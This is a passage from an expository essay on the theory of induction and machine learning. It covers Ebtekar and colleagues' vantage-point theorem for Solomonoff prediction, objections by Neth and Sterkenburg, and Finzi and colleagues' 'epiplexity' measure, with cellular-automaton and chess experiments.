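Their own answer builds on an idea from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. No predictor is best in every possible world, but most possible predictors are not available to anyone. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would predict them perfectly, but nobody can write it this year. A learner can therefore aim to do nearly as well as any available method.

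In the example with 19 numbers, a short, ordinary program can settle on *f*(*x*) = *x* after the first observation and then predict the other two correctly. No program could pick out the cubic rule at that stage unless its writer had built in the equivalent of the missing observations. The two rules therefore differ in whether a learner can reach them from what it has at that point, a difference that cannot be found by counting functions.

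That position depends on what the learner has. Someone who has memorised *Hamlet* needs only three words to identify the whole text, while someone who has never read it needs the text itself. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything available to a learner its "information vantage point", which may include training data, the web or the weights of a pretrained network. They change Solomonoff's method by letting its programs read all of this from a store *q*. A program can then be short because it uses something in *q*.

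Let *x* be the data to predict and *p* the code of a rival predictor. Their main theorem is:

loss of the ideal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ information in *p* about *x* that *q* lacks + a constant

The constant depends only on the choice of reference computer. The information is the amount by which the ideal predictor's loss would fall if it could read *p* as well as *q*. The proof follows from this definition:

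1. An ideal predictor that could read the rival's code could also run it, because "run that code" is one of the short programs it considers. Its loss would then be at most the rival's, plus a constant.
2. The rival's lead over the ideal predictor without the code is therefore no greater than the improvement that reading the code would bring, again plus a constant.
3. That improvement is, by definition, the information that the code holds about the data.

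Suppose that the data are the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and that from the learner's position they look like coin tosses. The ideal predictor loses about 1,000 bits. The results for four rivals, ignoring the constant, are:

| Contents of the rival's code | Rival's loss | Rival's lead | Information about the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general learning method | 1,000 bits | 0 | 0 |
| A million random digits | 1,000 bits | 0 | 0 |
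| 30 of the answers | 970 bits | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| All of the answers | 0 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

The limit still applies when a clever procedure writes the predictor. If the procedure takes *r* bits to describe, the code it writes will on average contain at most about *r* bits of new information about the data, even if the procedure uses random numbers. The chance of exceeding *r* by 20 bits is roughly one in a million, again ignoring a constant.

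The theorem helps researchers think about failures under distribution shift. For example, some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If the ideal predictor would avoid this mistake with the same data, a better algorithm might too. Otherwise, only more data or a new assumption can help. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version of "grue" for AI safety. When an AI system is trained on safe responses, those responses are also "saferous", meaning safe under the conditions of training and dangerous otherwise. The learner therefore needs something besides the responses to prefer "safe".

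The theorem rules out any realistic alternative that does much better than the ideal predictor. It does not guarantee that the ideal predictor will be right, because the world may have no pattern that any program can find. The theorem therefore does not answer Hume's question about the next loaf of bread.

### Objections to the ideal

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because some programs run for ever without printing anything further and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can approximate it by running all programs side by side and giving each *n*-bit program a share of 2<sup>−*n*</sup> of its time. A 100-bit program would then run about 10<sup>30</sup> times more slowly than it would alone.

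Goodman's difficulty about language also returns, because someone could design a computer on which the cubic rule is a one-word command and the straight line needs a long program. The usual reply is that switching computers changes the length of any program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, so the choice matters less as data accumulate. This helps little when a learner has only a few examples, because a translator could easily take 1,000 bits, while three observations in the 19-number example contain fewer than 13. Ebtekar and colleagues answer by putting translators for all available languages into the store, so that a program needs only a short reference to one of them. They accept that a learner does not choose its vantage point. Their answer therefore explains why a learner should use the bias it has, but it does not show that this bias suits the world.

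Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of the method cannot combine their two standard replies to critics. When critics object that its predictions depend on the choice of language, defenders reply that different versions of the method agree in the long run. When critics object that nobody can carry it out, defenders offer approximations that a computer can run. But no such approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal method.

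Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) questions whether the method supports Occam's razor or provides a theoretical ideal for machine learning. He had argued in 2016 that its real assumption is that the data come from a process a computer could carry out, and that it gives no independent reason to prefer simple theories. Ebtekar and colleagues also give up absolute simplicity, but they still regard the method as the right standard for learners with unlimited computing power. The disagreement is now mainly about how useful that standard is for learners with limited computing power.

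They point out another gap in their theorem. The theorem applies to log loss, where a predictor can hedge by giving each answer a probability. If the ideal predictor has to commit to 0 or 1, it gets every digit of some sequence wrong. Over 1,000 digits it makes 1,000 mistakes, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" makes at most 500, although neither contains any information about the sequence. Constructing such a sequence requires knowing what the incomputable predictor would do, so it is unlikely to arise naturally, but nobody has proved a general version of the theorem that covers this case.

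### What computation can add

AlphaZero's skill at chess looks like an exception to these limits. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training method also takes little space to describe. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet it ended with tens of millions of trained weights and played better than any person.

A smaller game shows where such skill comes from. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With 21 stones, the game can go 223,317 ways. Given enough time, a player could work through them all and find that the winning first move is to take one stone. A player who has noticed that leaving a multiple of four is always a winning move gets the same answer from one division. This shortcut follows from the rules, so it adds no information about the game, but a player with limited time needs it.

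The theory of Ebtekar and colleagues leaves out this difference because it ignores computing time. They remark that, with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, built a measure for learners with limited time. Among the programs that run within a time limit *T*, take the one that minimises:

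length of the program + bits needed to describe the data with the program's help

The first term is the "epiplexity" of the data, the structure that a learner can extract from them within its time limit. The second is the part that still looks random to that learner. If a secure generator turns a 128-bit key into a million digits, a learner with unlimited time could try every key and describe the digits with a short program. To a learner with realistic limits, the digits look almost entirely random and have almost no epiplexity.

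Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on simple cellular automata, rows of 64 cells that are each 0 or 1, with rules that take only eight bits to state. Language models saw a starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later:

| Rule | Progress in training | What the models found |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | finished quickly | little structure and little randomness |
| 30 | none | randomness and almost no structure |
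| 54 | slow and continuing | a lot of structure and some randomness |

The three rules are equally short, so the differences come from what happens when a computer applies them many times. Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and collide, and a model can learn how they behave without simulating every step. In a further test with 64 steps, models with more computing time learned more of this structure, up to a threshold. Beyond it, models that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, and the measured structure suddenly fell. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned to apply the simple rule step by step. The other models did not have enough computing time to do this, so they used what they had learned about the patterns instead.

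The form of the data can matter as well. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written in two ways, with the moves before the final position or after it. Models that saw the position first had the harder task of working out the moves that led to it, and they learned more structure by this measure. After further training on 50,000 examples, both kinds of model were equally good at chess puzzles, but the position-first models were much better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues stress that more structure does not guarantee success on a particular new task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it.

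A learner can acquire a skill that the source of its data never used. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason back from the clues. In one experiment, researchers hid some cells in the starting row of a rule 30 cellular automaton, so a model had to infer them from the later row as it appeared. The models learned to do this, although the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

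The self-play of Cowsik and colleagues fits this account, since it taught general patterns but no facts. Self-play works so well in chess because the rules determine the result of every possible game. Nothing similar determines whether "mirrok" applies to dogs, so a traveller could think about the one animal for a year and be no closer to knowing. Practice inside a learned world model lies between these cases, because computation can work out whatever the model implies, including its mistakes. If the model is wrong about how cars brake on ice, a driving program that practises in it for a million miles will learn to brake in a way that suits the model but may fail on real ice.
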